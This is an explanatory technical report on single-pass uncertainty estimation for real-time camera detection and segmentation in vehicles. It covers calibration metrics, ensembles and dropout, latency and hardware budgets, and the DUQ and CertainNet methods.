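# Single-Pass Uncertainty Estimation for Real-Time Embedded Perception

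## What an uncertainty estimate has to tell a perception system

Single-pass uncertainty estimation methods let a neural network produce both a prediction and a measure of how far to trust it from one run on each input. This report mainly covers their use in perception, where networks in cars, drones and robots turn camera images into a list of objects (detection) or a class for every pixel (segmentation). These networks run many times a second on a small onboard computer. The established ways of measuring uncertainty run several networks, or one network many times, which usually takes more time and memory than the onboard computer has available.

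Suppose a carmaker trains a camera detector only on clear days, and the car then drives into fog. Engineers call this difference between training inputs and inputs in use a distribution shift. The detector keeps returning scored boxes without raising an error, but more of the boxes may be wrong and it may miss more road users. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured a similar case with YOLOv8x, an off-the-shelf detector whose weights they left unchanged. A single score threshold for all kinds of bad weather, meant to limit missed objects to 20%, missed 25.1% in fog. On a second dataset, a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. The exact fog figure deserves little weight because it comes from a small collection of 1,027 photographs covering fog, rain, snow and sand. They also observe that a missed object leaves no trace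 at run time, which is true regardless of sample size.

### Why a high score need not mean a high chance of being right

A detector has a backbone and a head. The backbone turns the image into features, the vectors of numbers that represent the input just before the head, and the head turns those features into classes and boxes. For each candidate box the head first computes a raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

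$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A softmax converts logits of 4 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist into scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. People commonly read the largest score as the network's confidence. Doubling all three logits raises the car's score to 0.997 without changing the order of the classes.

That reading can fail because softmax only compares the known classes with one another. Logits of 14, 11 and 10 give exactly the same output as 4, 1 and 0. If the detector draws a box around a deer in the fog, the probabilities for car, pedestrian and cyclist must still add up to one. The backbone may also map the deer to much the same features as a familiar object (feature collapse), and then the head cannot tell them apart. Some detectors instead pass each logit through a sigmoid function, which scores every class separately between 0 and 1. These scores need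 not add up to one, but they can be just as overconfident.

Training can also make a network overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared an old five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest that once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence, though they do not claim to have proved this is the cause. In one of their runs, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. Newer architectures are often better calibrated, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.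 Overconfidence is still common enough that an engineer has to check for it, and a check on clear-day images does not show whether the network is overconfident in fog.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, a detector trained on clear-day images has high epistemic uncertainty in fog, and training it on a large set of labelled foggy images would remove much of that uncertainty.

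Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. When fog reduces a distant object to a few grey pixels, those pixels may fit a cyclist and a signpost equally well, and training on more images of the same kind will not help the system tell which it is.

Fog raises both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Among the causes listed in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021), fog counts as both a change in real-world conditions and a loss of information in the measurement. A carmaker can reduce the epistemic part by collecting foggy images, but the aleatoric part calls for slower driving or another sensor. A radar return might well separate a cyclist from a signpost, so aleatoric uncertainty is "irreducible" only for a given set of inputs. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, also notes that measuring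 additional features can lower aleatoric uncertainty.

Researchers also use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces part of the confusion to an influential 2017 computer-vision paper that gave each term several meanings.

### Uncertainty from disagreement

A deep ensemble is a set of networks, often five, trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. The labels in the training set push all five toward the same answers on clear-day images. The set has no labeled fog images, so the networks can extrapolate differently in fog, and the spread of their answers serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

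The usual calculation uses entropy, written $H$, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. With $M$ networks giving distributions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average $\bar p$:

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Two networks classify a grey shape that could be a pedestrian or a post. If both return 0.5 for pedestrian, the average is 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. Both outputs indicate that the image is ambiguous. If one network returns 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average and the total uncertainty are unchanged, but each network alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, and disagreement makes up the remaining 0.92 bits. The averaged probability cannot distinguish these two cases.

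Uncertainty in box positions can be split the same way, using variances. Suppose three networks place the left edge of a car at pixels 310, 312 and 314, each with a predicted variance of 1. The aleatoric part is the mean of the predicted variances, 1, and the epistemic part is the variance of the three positions, 2.7.

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout estimates uncertainty from the spread of a single trained network's outputs. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. MC dropout keeps doing this after training and runs the network several times on the same image. The thinned versions all stay close to one trained solution, whereas separately trained networks settle in different ones. Gillis and Trappenberg give this as the reason MC dropout tends to understate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. Both MC dropout and the use of separately trained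 networks multiply the computation per image, so a vehicle seldom has enough computing power for either.

Writing uncertainty as a sum of two parts does not guarantee that the parts can be estimated separately. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) computed both parts for twelve methods on ImageNet, a large image classification dataset. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, so an image high in one was usually high in the other. Some correlation is real, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

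### Three jobs

It is therefore safer to ask what an estimate is for than to rely on the kind of uncertainty in its name. Engineers want three things from it, and papers often conflate them.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying inputs that are unlike the training data, whether or not the prediction is right. For the car in fog, the uncertainty estimate should rise for the whole frame, and the car can then slow down or save the image for labelling.

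Error ranking means giving wrong predictions a higher uncertainty than right ones. It lets the system discard or double-check the most doubtful bounding boxes first. Only the order matters, so the values can be on any scale.

An estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 are right. Software needs calibration whenever it weighs false alarms against misses. Taylor and colleagues, for example, propose keeping a box when its probability of being a real object is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the number of false alarms the operator will accept to avoid one miss. With $\lambda = 4$, the threshold is 0.2. If only one in twenty boxes with a stated probability of 0.2 is real in fog, keeping those boxes produces nineteen false alarms for each miss avoided, instead of the four the operator accepted.

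### Putting numbers on them

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. An evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose the detector returns 100 boxes in fog. Sixty have a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of them are right (0.75). The other forty have a confidence of 0.6, and 22 of them are right (0.55). The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the boxes, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. For detectors, accuracy is replaced by precision, the share of reported boxes that match a real object. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) uses this version for 3D detection from cameras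 and from LiDAR. The result depends somewhat on how the confidence values are binned.

Error-ranking AUROC is the probability that a wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a right one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two wrong boxes have uncertainties of 0.7 and 0.4, and three right boxes have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the wrong box has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. OOD detection also uses AUROC, but to compare unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones, so readers have to check which of the two a paper reports. The word "calibration" is also ambiguous. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2022) uses it for error ranking, because most of the single-pass methods tested return distances or densities, and ECE needs probabilities.

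Coverage at a fixed risk shows how the ranking of predictions by uncertainty affects how many the system can use. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system keeps, and risk is the error rate among those it keeps. Suppose ten predictions are ordered from least to most uncertain, and the sixth, ninth and tenth are wrong. At an allowed risk of 20%, the system can keep the first eight (one error in eight, 12.5%) but not the first nine (two in nine, 22%), so coverage is 80%. If a poorer estimate puts the same three errors in fourth, sixth and tenth place, the system can keep only the first five, and coverage drops to 50% with no change in the detector. Coverage also depends on how many errors the detector makes. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two methods that ranked errors best did worse than others when the network could decline the most uncertain images, because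 they classified images less accurately.

### Good at one job, bad at another

An uncertainty estimate can do well at one of calibration, ranking and OOD detection and badly at another. In the earlier example, 67 of the 100 foggy boxes are right. If every box had a confidence of 0.67, the ECE would be zero, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and the estimate would be useless for ranking. If every right box had a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, the ranking would be perfect, but the average confidence would be 0.98 against a precision of 0.67, and the ECE would be 0.31 with bins 0.1 wide. A fog sensor that gives one reading per image would be an excellent OOD detector for this car, but it could not rank two boxes in the same frame.

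Real methods show the same split, at least in image classification. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of each training class, was the best detector of corrupted images in the ImageNet tests of Mucsányi and colleagues, but it could not separate right from wrong predictions on ordinary ones. (Its lead was narrow in another way: they had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and it vanished at the next level up.)

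Temperature scaling, by contrast, cut the ECE sharply in the same ImageNet tests but ranked errors no better than the plain network. It divides all logits by a single number fitted on held-out data, which leaves the predicted class, and so the accuracy, unchanged, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains. Dividing by 2 lowers the car's score in the earlier example from 0.997 back to 0.936. Because the method applies the same correction to every input, a temperature fitted on clear days may not suit fog.

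How useful even a plain network's uncertainty estimate is depends on the task. Using the benchmark in the *probly* software package, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary single ImageNet classifier was highly competitive for selecting which predictions to withhold. Deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting images from entirely different datasets.

A detector can also miss an object entirely, which classification results cannot reveal. ECE, error-ranking AUROC and coverage, when computed over boxes, include only the boxes the detector reported. A pedestrian without a box has no score to rank or calibrate, so only a warning about the frame or region can help. Segmentation is easier in this respect because every pixel receives a class, so every error has an uncertainty value.

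### What "single-pass" promises

A single-pass method gets both a prediction and its uncertainty from one run of the network on each input. Being single-pass doesn't determine which tasks a method does well. Many of these methods are designed to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and in tests by Postels and colleagues, most of them were worse than ensembles at ranking errors under distribution shift.

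A single-pass method can still require extra computation and memory. Gillis and Trappenberg measure computation in multiples of one ordinary network and list most single-pass methods at one. That is adequate for comparison with an ensemble at five, but too coarse for a computer with a few milliseconds to spare. In the method of Beemelmanns and colleagues, for example, the detector runs once and produces a vector of 256 numbers for each candidate object. A separate density model for each class, 32 blocks deep, then processes that vector to measure how closely it resembles those of correct detections in the training data. The backbone does no additional work, but the density models use memory, and their computation grows with the number of candidates and classes.

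## Working out how much computation uncertainty may use

A car's computer has a fixed time to process each camera frame, and several networks usually share it. An engineer can therefore work out how much time an uncertainty estimate may take before looking at any particular method. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and describe no real car. A camera delivers 30 frames a second, and a detector needs 12 ms per frame on the accelerator, the part of the chip that runs neural networks. The frame period is

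$$T = \frac{1000\ \text{ms}}{30} = 33.3\ \text{ms}$$

If the detector were the only network running on the accelerator, 21.3 ms of each period would remain for estimating uncertainty. A real car has less time because other networks run on the same chip and some frames take longer than average.

### From the frame period to one network's share

The frame period limits how much work the accelerator can do per frame. Delay, the time between capturing an image and acting on it, is also limited. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added artificial delay to networks that drive a car from camera images. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the cars completed 92 to 100% of routes, although collision rates reached 25% in some configurations. Collisions jumped at 150 ms, and at 200 ms the cars completed at most about 8%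 of routes. Given the collision rates at delays up to 100 ms, designs should treat 100 ms as an upper limit and aim for less.

The detector gets only part of the allowed delay, because tracking, planning and control come after it. The driving system in *Beyond Planning* (2026) ran at 20 cycles a second, and perception took about 16 ms of each 50 ms cycle, more than any other part. When perception ran less often and the car held its last command between results, driving performance collapsed at five results a second. When a fast controller that took under 0.5 ms kept updating the command between results, the driving score barely changed. A car with such a controller could run perception less often and use the time saved to estimate uncertainty, but it would also notice a new pedestrian later.

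Other networks need the accelerator too. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) covers driving networks that share a chip with one to nine chains of cockpit tasks, under end-to-end deadlines of 80 to 100 ms. Under one scheduler, the 99th-percentile latency of the driving tasks (the time within which 99% of runs finish) fell from 130 to 30 ms as the number of processing blocks grew. Interpreting a figure like 12 ms therefore requires knowing the share of the chip that was available. If the other networks in the example need half of each period, the detector and its uncertainty estimate share the remaining 16.7 ms, which leaves 4.7 ms for uncertainty.

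Some hardware lets the engineer fix the share in advance. On NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, developers can split the graphics processor (GPU) into isolated parts, so that a critical network keeps its own capacity while less urgent ones run beside it. The detector can then use the whole 33.3 ms, but it will probably need more than 12 ms because it has only part of the GPU.

### Planning for slow frames

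*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025), an industry benchmark for car computers, reports the 99.9th percentile of latency for driving tasks instead of the average. This percentile is a compromise between catching irregular delays and keeping a test run to about a day. At 30 frames a second, about one frame in a thousand takes longer than this, or one every 33 seconds (108 an hour). The 99.9th percentile is not a worst case, so the car still needs a rule for late frames, such as reusing the previous boxes with higher uncertainty.

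Busy traffic is one cause of slow frames. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reported months of road tests in which perception took longer when obstacles were close and dense. Most of that delay came from LiDAR processing, but a camera detector can also slow down if its later stages process candidate boxes one at a time. Uncertainty methods can add to the delay too. For example, the density models of Beemelmanns and colleagues need more computation when there are more candidates. The road tests also showed that software modules rank differently depending on whether they are compared by average time, maximum time or a high percentile such as the 99th. The module that built a grid of occupied space had a low average time but a high maximum.

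Competition between programs can cause much longer delays. In *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a detector and a segmentation network processed the same camera images alongside another perception module, and the longest total delay was nearly 4,000 ms. The software that passed messages between the programs added much of the variation, so timing each network alone would have missed it.

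Suppose the example detector takes 12 ms on average but 15 ms at the 99.9th percentile. A method that multiplies the detector's running time could then multiply it by at most 33.3/15 = 2.2, whereas using the average would give 33.3/12 = 2.8.

### Memory, bandwidth and power

NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* lists the specifications of two generations of car computer, Orin and the newer Thor. The last row of the table is the peak arithmetic divided by the peak bandwidth.

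| | DRIVE AGX Orin | DRIVE AGX Thor |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 254 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GB | 64 GB |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 200 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Operations per byte moved | 1,270 | 3,660 |

Memory capacity is seldom the limit on computers of this size. The segmentation network in MLPerf Automotive, DeepLabv3+, has 40 million weights. At two bytes each, one copy needs 80 MB and five copies need 400 MB, a little over 1% of Orin's memory. Smaller car chips have less of it, and the other networks need memory too.

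Bandwidth is more often a problem, because a network also moves its activations, the values each layer passes to the next. A layer with 64 channels at 1920 × 1080 pixels produces 265 MB of activations at two bytes each. Writing them to memory and reading them back takes 2.7 ms at Orin's peak bandwidth. A method that stores a variance next to every activation doubles that traffic, unless the compiler can keep the values on the chip between layers.

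Thor has 3.9 times Orin's peak arithmetic throughput but only 1.4 times its memory bandwidth. A convolution does many operations on each number it reads, so it may benefit from most of the extra arithmetic throughput. Simple operations on each activation, which are common in uncertainty layers, will run closer to 1.4 times as fast.

The 8-bit figures can also overstate the computation available. Orin's 254 trillion operations per second include 87 trillion on a separate deep learning accelerator, which a network running only on the GPU does not use. For 32-bit numbers, NVIDIA gives Orin a peak of 5.2 trillion, about one-fiftieth of the 8-bit figure. An uncertainty calculation that needs 32-bit precision can therefore take longer than one would expect from its small number of operations.

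Power is the remaining limit. Shojaei and colleagues put the power use of car chips at tens to hundreds of watts, and NVIDIA (2025) gives 350 watts for the whole Thor developer kit. Five networks do five times the arithmetic of one and use correspondingly more energy, even if they finish in time. A computer that reaches its power or temperature limit lowers its clock speeds, which slows every network on it. *Taming Asynchronous CPU-GPU Coupling for Frequency-aware Latency Estimation on Mobile Edge* (Chen, You and colleagues, 2026) studied this on Jetson boards, including the AGX Orin, which has 319 combinations of processor and GPU clock speeds. For three image classification networks, latency predictions that assumed fixed clock speeds were wrong by 44.5% on average.

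### What fits into 33.3 ms

Suppose the illustrative detector spends 11 of its 12 ms on the backbone and 1 ms on the head. The table compares several ways of adding uncertainty estimation, first when the detector has the accelerator to itself and then when it has the accelerator for half of each period.

| Method | Calculation | Time | Fits 33.3 ms | Fits 16.7 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector without uncertainty | 11 + 1 | 12 ms | yes | yes |
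| Ten samples of the head | 11 + 10 × 1 | 21 ms | yes | no |
| One pass at 2.9 times the cost | 2.9 × 12 | 34.8 ms | no | no |
| Five ensemble members in sequence | 5 × 12 | 60 ms | no | no |
| Ten dropout runs of the whole network | 10 × 12 | 120 ms | no | no |

A factor of 2.9 is realistic for variance propagation, which typically takes two to three times as much computation as an ordinary pass. Each frame then finishes only 1.5 ms late, but the delay accumulates. If the computer processes every frame in order, it is a whole frame behind after 23 frames, which is less than a second, and has to start dropping frames. This could be acceptable if the car can work with 28.7 frames a second. Otherwise, the single-pass method is too slow here, while a sampling method meets the deadline.

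The budget also limits the factor by which any method may multiply the detector's time. The limit is 33.3/12 = 2.8 if the detector has the accelerator to itself and 16.7/12 = 1.4 if it has half of each period.

All this assumes that the detector is already fast enough. On a V100 server GPU, the MLPerf Automotive reference versions of the SSD detector and DeepLabv3+ had 99.9th-percentile latencies of 592 ms and 1,728 ms at 3840 × 2160 pixels, the resolution of some current car cameras. Companies can speed up these reference versions considerably, but an engineer may still have to reduce the image size to leave time for estimating uncertainty.

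### Running copies side by side

The 60 and 120 ms in the table are for copies that run one after another. Running them in parallel helps only if a single copy leaves part of the accelerator idle. Let $u$ be the share of the accelerator's capacity that one copy uses, and $t_1$ its running time. The time for $M$ copies is then at least

$$t_M \ge t_1 \cdot \max(1,\; M u)$$

If one copy of the 12 ms detector uses 30% of the accelerator, five copies need 1.5 times its capacity and take at least 18 ms. If one copy uses 80%, five take at least 48 ms. Five copies can meet the 33.3 ms deadline only if $u$, the fraction of the accelerator that one copy uses, is below 0.56. They usually take longer than these minimums because they also compete for memory bandwidth.

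A small network may have too little work to fill a large GPU, which leaves some capacity idle. Chen and colleagues describe another cause, in which a main processor running at a low clock speed may issue commands too slowly to keep the GPU busy. Either way, other networks in the car may already be using that spare capacity. An ensemble that adds little running time on a large server GPU can also add more on a smaller chip, where one copy already fills most of the accelerator.

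Dropout runs are easier to batch than ensemble members. They use the same weights, so the software can process ten copies of the image as one batch, with different units switched off for each copy. Ensemble members have different weights, so the accelerator has to load each set.

### Sampling only the head

Sampling the head alone is the cheap alternative that an engineer should rule out first. The backbone runs once and keeps its features in memory. The head then runs several times on those features, either with dropout or as several separately trained heads. With backbone time $t_b$, head time $t_h$ and $S$ samples, the total is

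$$t = t_b + S\,t_h$$

In the example, 22 samples fit into 33.3 ms and five fit into 16.7 ms. Sampling the head requires only small changes to an existing detector. If it fits the time budget, being faster than a full ensemble is not enough to justify a single-pass method, which must give better uncertainty estimates than the sampled head or use less computation.

Head sampling measures uncertainty about the head's weights but not about the backbone's. All the samples start from the same features, so after feature collapse every version of the head may agree on the same wrong class. An engineer can test for this by checking whether the spread of the samples rises on images unlike the training data. If it doesn't, the engineer can reject head sampling as unreliable, even if it is fast enough.

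The saving also depends on where the dropout is. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) lists several detectors with dropout only in the head, and one based on YOLOv3 with dropout after every convolutional layer. The YOLOv3 version has to rerun the backbone for each sample because the backbone's features change every time.

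### Measured times from 2020

Feng and colleagues timed the main approaches on one detector, RetinaNet, using a Titan V desktop GPU. The plain detector ran at 22.0 frames a second, or 45 ms per frame. With ten MC dropout runs per frame, it ran at 2.2 to 2.6 frames a second. Two five-member ensembles ran at 3.4 and 6.1. They concluded that the small gains in uncertainty quality did not justify the extra computation sampling requires, at least for a detector trained on about 70,000 images.

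These frame rates are outdated because both the detector and the GPU are old, but sampling still slows newer detectors. In netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), the small YOLO11n ran at about 750 frames a second on a server GPU, and its MC dropout version ran at about 200.

The older timings remain useful for their proportions. Feng and colleagues placed dropout only in RetinaNet's detection head, yet ten runs took 383 ms, against 67 ms for the same detector without dropout. If one part of the work runs once and the rest runs ten times, the shared part takes about 32 ms and each repetition about 35 ms. This rough estimate suggests that sampling the head adds little time only when the head is much smaller than RetinaNet's.

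Post-processing also made a large difference to running time. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the best one. Feng and colleagues replaced NMS with a statistical merging of the overlapping boxes, which improved the uncertainty estimates for box positions. The network still ran once, but the time per frame rose from 67 to 103 ms. That 36 ms increase alone is longer than the frame period of a 30-frame-per-second camera. The ensemble that merged its boxes before NMS took 165 ms, and the one that merged them after NMS took 299 ms.

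### Measuring on the target computer

A published frame rate may leave out such steps, so the engineer has to time the complete system. *EdgeVTP* (Kim, Neff and colleagues, 2026) did this on two Jetson-class boards for networks that predict vehicles' paths. Much of the delay came from finding which vehicles were near one another, which took longer in dense traffic. *EdgeVTP* capped the number of neighbors per vehicle to keep the time predictable. A detector could similarly cap the number of boxes that receive an uncertainty estimate, if the car treats the remaining boxes as uncertain.

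For a camera detector, the measurement could go as follows:

1. Compile the complete model for the target computer, including the uncertainty calculation, at the numerical precision that the car will use.
2. Select the car's power mode and let the computer warm up until its temperature and clock speeds settle.
3. Process one frame at a time (batch size one). MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, considers this the closest match to frames arriving from a vehicle's sensors. Collecting eight frames into a batch would make the first one wait 233 ms.
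4. Send frames at the camera's rate while the car's other networks are running. Sending each frame as soon as the last one finishes gives the detector's top speed but does not show whether a queue builds up.
5. Start the clock when the image arrives in memory and stop it when the final boxes and their uncertainties are ready. Make the program wait for the GPU to finish, because the main processor can issue its commands and move on while the GPU is still working.
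6. Include crowded scenes, since the number of boxes affects the time for NMS and for some uncertainty methods.
7. Report the median, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, the maximum and the share of frames that missed the deadline. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* specifies 6,636 frames for back-to-back tests and 100,000 for tests at a constant rate. Only six or seven frames in the shorter test are slower than the 99.9th percentile. The longer test has about a hundred such frames and takes 56 minutes at 30 frames a second.
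8. Repeat the test on the same frames without the uncertainty calculation, and compare latency, peak memory and power.

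## Measuring distance and density in the network's features

Distance and density methods detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far their features lie from those of the training images. This is one of the least computationally demanding approaches, because a detector's backbone already computes features for every image in a single run. The methods work only if the backbone keeps the features of unfamiliar inputs apart from those of familiar ones, which ordinary training does not ensure.

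### How features collapse

Training rewards a network for telling the known classes apart, so the network can discard anything in the image that does not help with this. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term feature collapse and illustrated its cause with a small example. Each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both usually within a few units of zero. The label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, so the best classifier ignores $x_2$. It can then give the input (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), although no training example came anywhere near (1, 1000). The labels alone cannot show whether $x_2$ is safe to ignore. The classifier would be right to ignore it if it were the temperature on a distant planet, but would miss a warning sign if it were a patient's blood value.

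The usual remedy is to require that distances between features reflect distances between inputs, within limits. For a backbone $f$ and any two images $x_1$ and $x_2$, the two-sided or bi-Lipschitz condition is

$$K_L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; K_U\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

If $K_L$ is 0.5 and $K_U$ is 2, two images at a distance of 10 must have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower limit rules out feature collapse. The upper limit keeps small changes, such as sensor noise, from moving the features far. The upper limit alone would not be enough, because a backbone that gave every image the same features would satisfy it.

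The condition works poorly for camera images because it usually measures the distance between them pixel by pixel. In a grayscale frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels, brightening every pixel by 5 gray levels moves the image by a distance of 7,200. A distant pedestrian who changes 1,000 pixels by 100 levels each moves it by only about 3,200. A backbone that preserved these distances would react more to the change in light than to the pedestrian. In their 2022 benchmark, Postels and colleagues suspected that this was why enforcing the condition more strongly did not reliably improve uncertainty estimates.

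Enforcing the lower limit can also cost accuracy, because the network has to represent changes that are irrelevant to the task.

### DUQ: one center per class

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed, replaces the softmax head with one center for each class. A learned matrix $W_c$ turns the backbone's features into a vector of $n$ numbers for class $c$. The score for that class then depends on how far the vector lies from the center $e_c$:

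$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c f(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The numerator is the mean squared distance from the center. The length scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the denominator is 0.08, so a mean squared distance of 0.01 gives a score of $e^{-0.125} = 0.88$ and one of 0.09 gives $e^{-1.125} = 0.32$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the same two distances would give 0.61 and 0.01. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and its uncertainty is one minus that score. For $\sigma = 0.2$, the uncertainties are 0.12 and 0.68.

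Unlike softmax probabilities, DUQ's scores do not have to add up to one, so a deer whose features are far from the centers for car, pedestrian and cyclist can score close to zero for all three.

During training, DUQ treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss for the correct class is $-\log K_c$, which is the mean squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$ (0.125 and 1.125 in the example). Minimizing it pulls each image's vector toward the center of its own class, and the terms for the other classes push the vector away from their centers.

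The centers themselves are moving averages. After each batch of training images, DUQ updates a running count $n_c$ and a running sum $m_c$ for each class:

$$n_c \leftarrow \gamma n_c + (1-\gamma)N_c, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_i W_c f(x_i), \qquad e_c = \frac{m_c}{n_c}$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of images of class $c$ in the batch, the sum runs over those images, and $\gamma$ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. If every batch has the same number of images of the class, then with a $\gamma$ of 0.99 each batch moves the center 1% of the way toward that batch's average, and the last 69 batches carry half the weight in the center's position. Earlier networks of this type were hard to train because their centers were unstable, and the slow update largely solved this on small datasets.

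Nothing so far prevents feature collapse. For that, DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\left[\,\Bigl\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \Bigr\rVert^2 - 1\right]^2$$

The gradient measures how much the sum of the scores changes when the pixels change slightly. The penalty grows if the scores change too much or hardly at all. When van Amersfoort and colleagues penalized only large changes, on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, the network was confident in regions far from any training data. They call their explanation of why the two-sided version works speculative. At each image, the penalty controls the change in only one direction, so mathematically the features could still collapse in all the others.

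### How well DUQ works, and where training fails

In their main test, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and measured how well they recognized photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. DUQ reached an OOD detection AUROC of 0.927, close to the 0.933 of a five-member ensemble and above the 0.906 of an ordinary softmax network. Without the gradient penalty, DUQ reached only 0.861, so the centers alone did worse than the softmax network. The penalty lowered classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%.

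DUQ's lead over an ordinary network may depend on the backbone. When Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with a larger network in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, DUQ scored 93.7 out of 100 and the plain softmax scored 94.4. Strengthening the penalty does not always improve the result either. When van Amersfoort and colleagues trained on clothing images and used handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data, a weak penalty raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but a penalty twenty times stronger lowered it to 0.934.

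An engineer also has to choose the penalty's strength without seeing the conditions the car will meet. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues needed no unfamiliar images to choose either the strength or the length scale. They chose the strength that best separated correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary validation images, and they chose the length scale by accuracy.

DUQ took 25% longer than an ordinary network at run time. The same increase would raise the illustrative detector's time from 12 ms to 15 ms, which fits even the half-share budget of 16.7 ms. DUQ saves almost no training time over five ordinary networks, because its penalty requires differentiating through a gradient. One pass over the training data took 103 seconds, compared with 105 for five ordinary networks and 21 for one.

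More classes make DUQ much harder to train. Three research groups ran into trouble on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and each suspected a different part of the method:

- Postels and colleagues blamed the centers, which become noisy when each class has few images. DUQ also failed to converge in their segmentation tests.
- Mukhoti and colleagues pointed to the loss that treats each class as a separate question.
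- *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) suspected the gradient penalty. Replacing it with spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input, made training possible, but only with carefully chosen settings.

The size of the head may add to the difficulty. With 512 features and 512-dimensional centers, the setting Hofman and colleagues use in *probly*, the head needs 2.6 million weights for ten classes, compared with about 5,000 for a softmax head. For a hundred classes it needs 26 million, more than twice as many as a small backbone such as ResNet-18. Driving detectors with three to ten classes avoid this problem, but they have to handle far more background than objects.

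Another way to avoid the penalty is to build the two limits into the network's layers, so that training cannot violate them. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) combined a backbone built this way with DUQ's centers.

### CertainNet: from whole images to boxes

*CertainNet* (Gasperini, Haug and colleagues, 2021) adapts DUQ to detect objects in camera images. It builds on CenterNet, which computes a heatmap for each class, places an object at each peak, and predicts a box size at every heatmap position. CertainNet replaces the ordinary heatmap score with DUQ's score, so each value depends on the distance between the local features and the center for that class.

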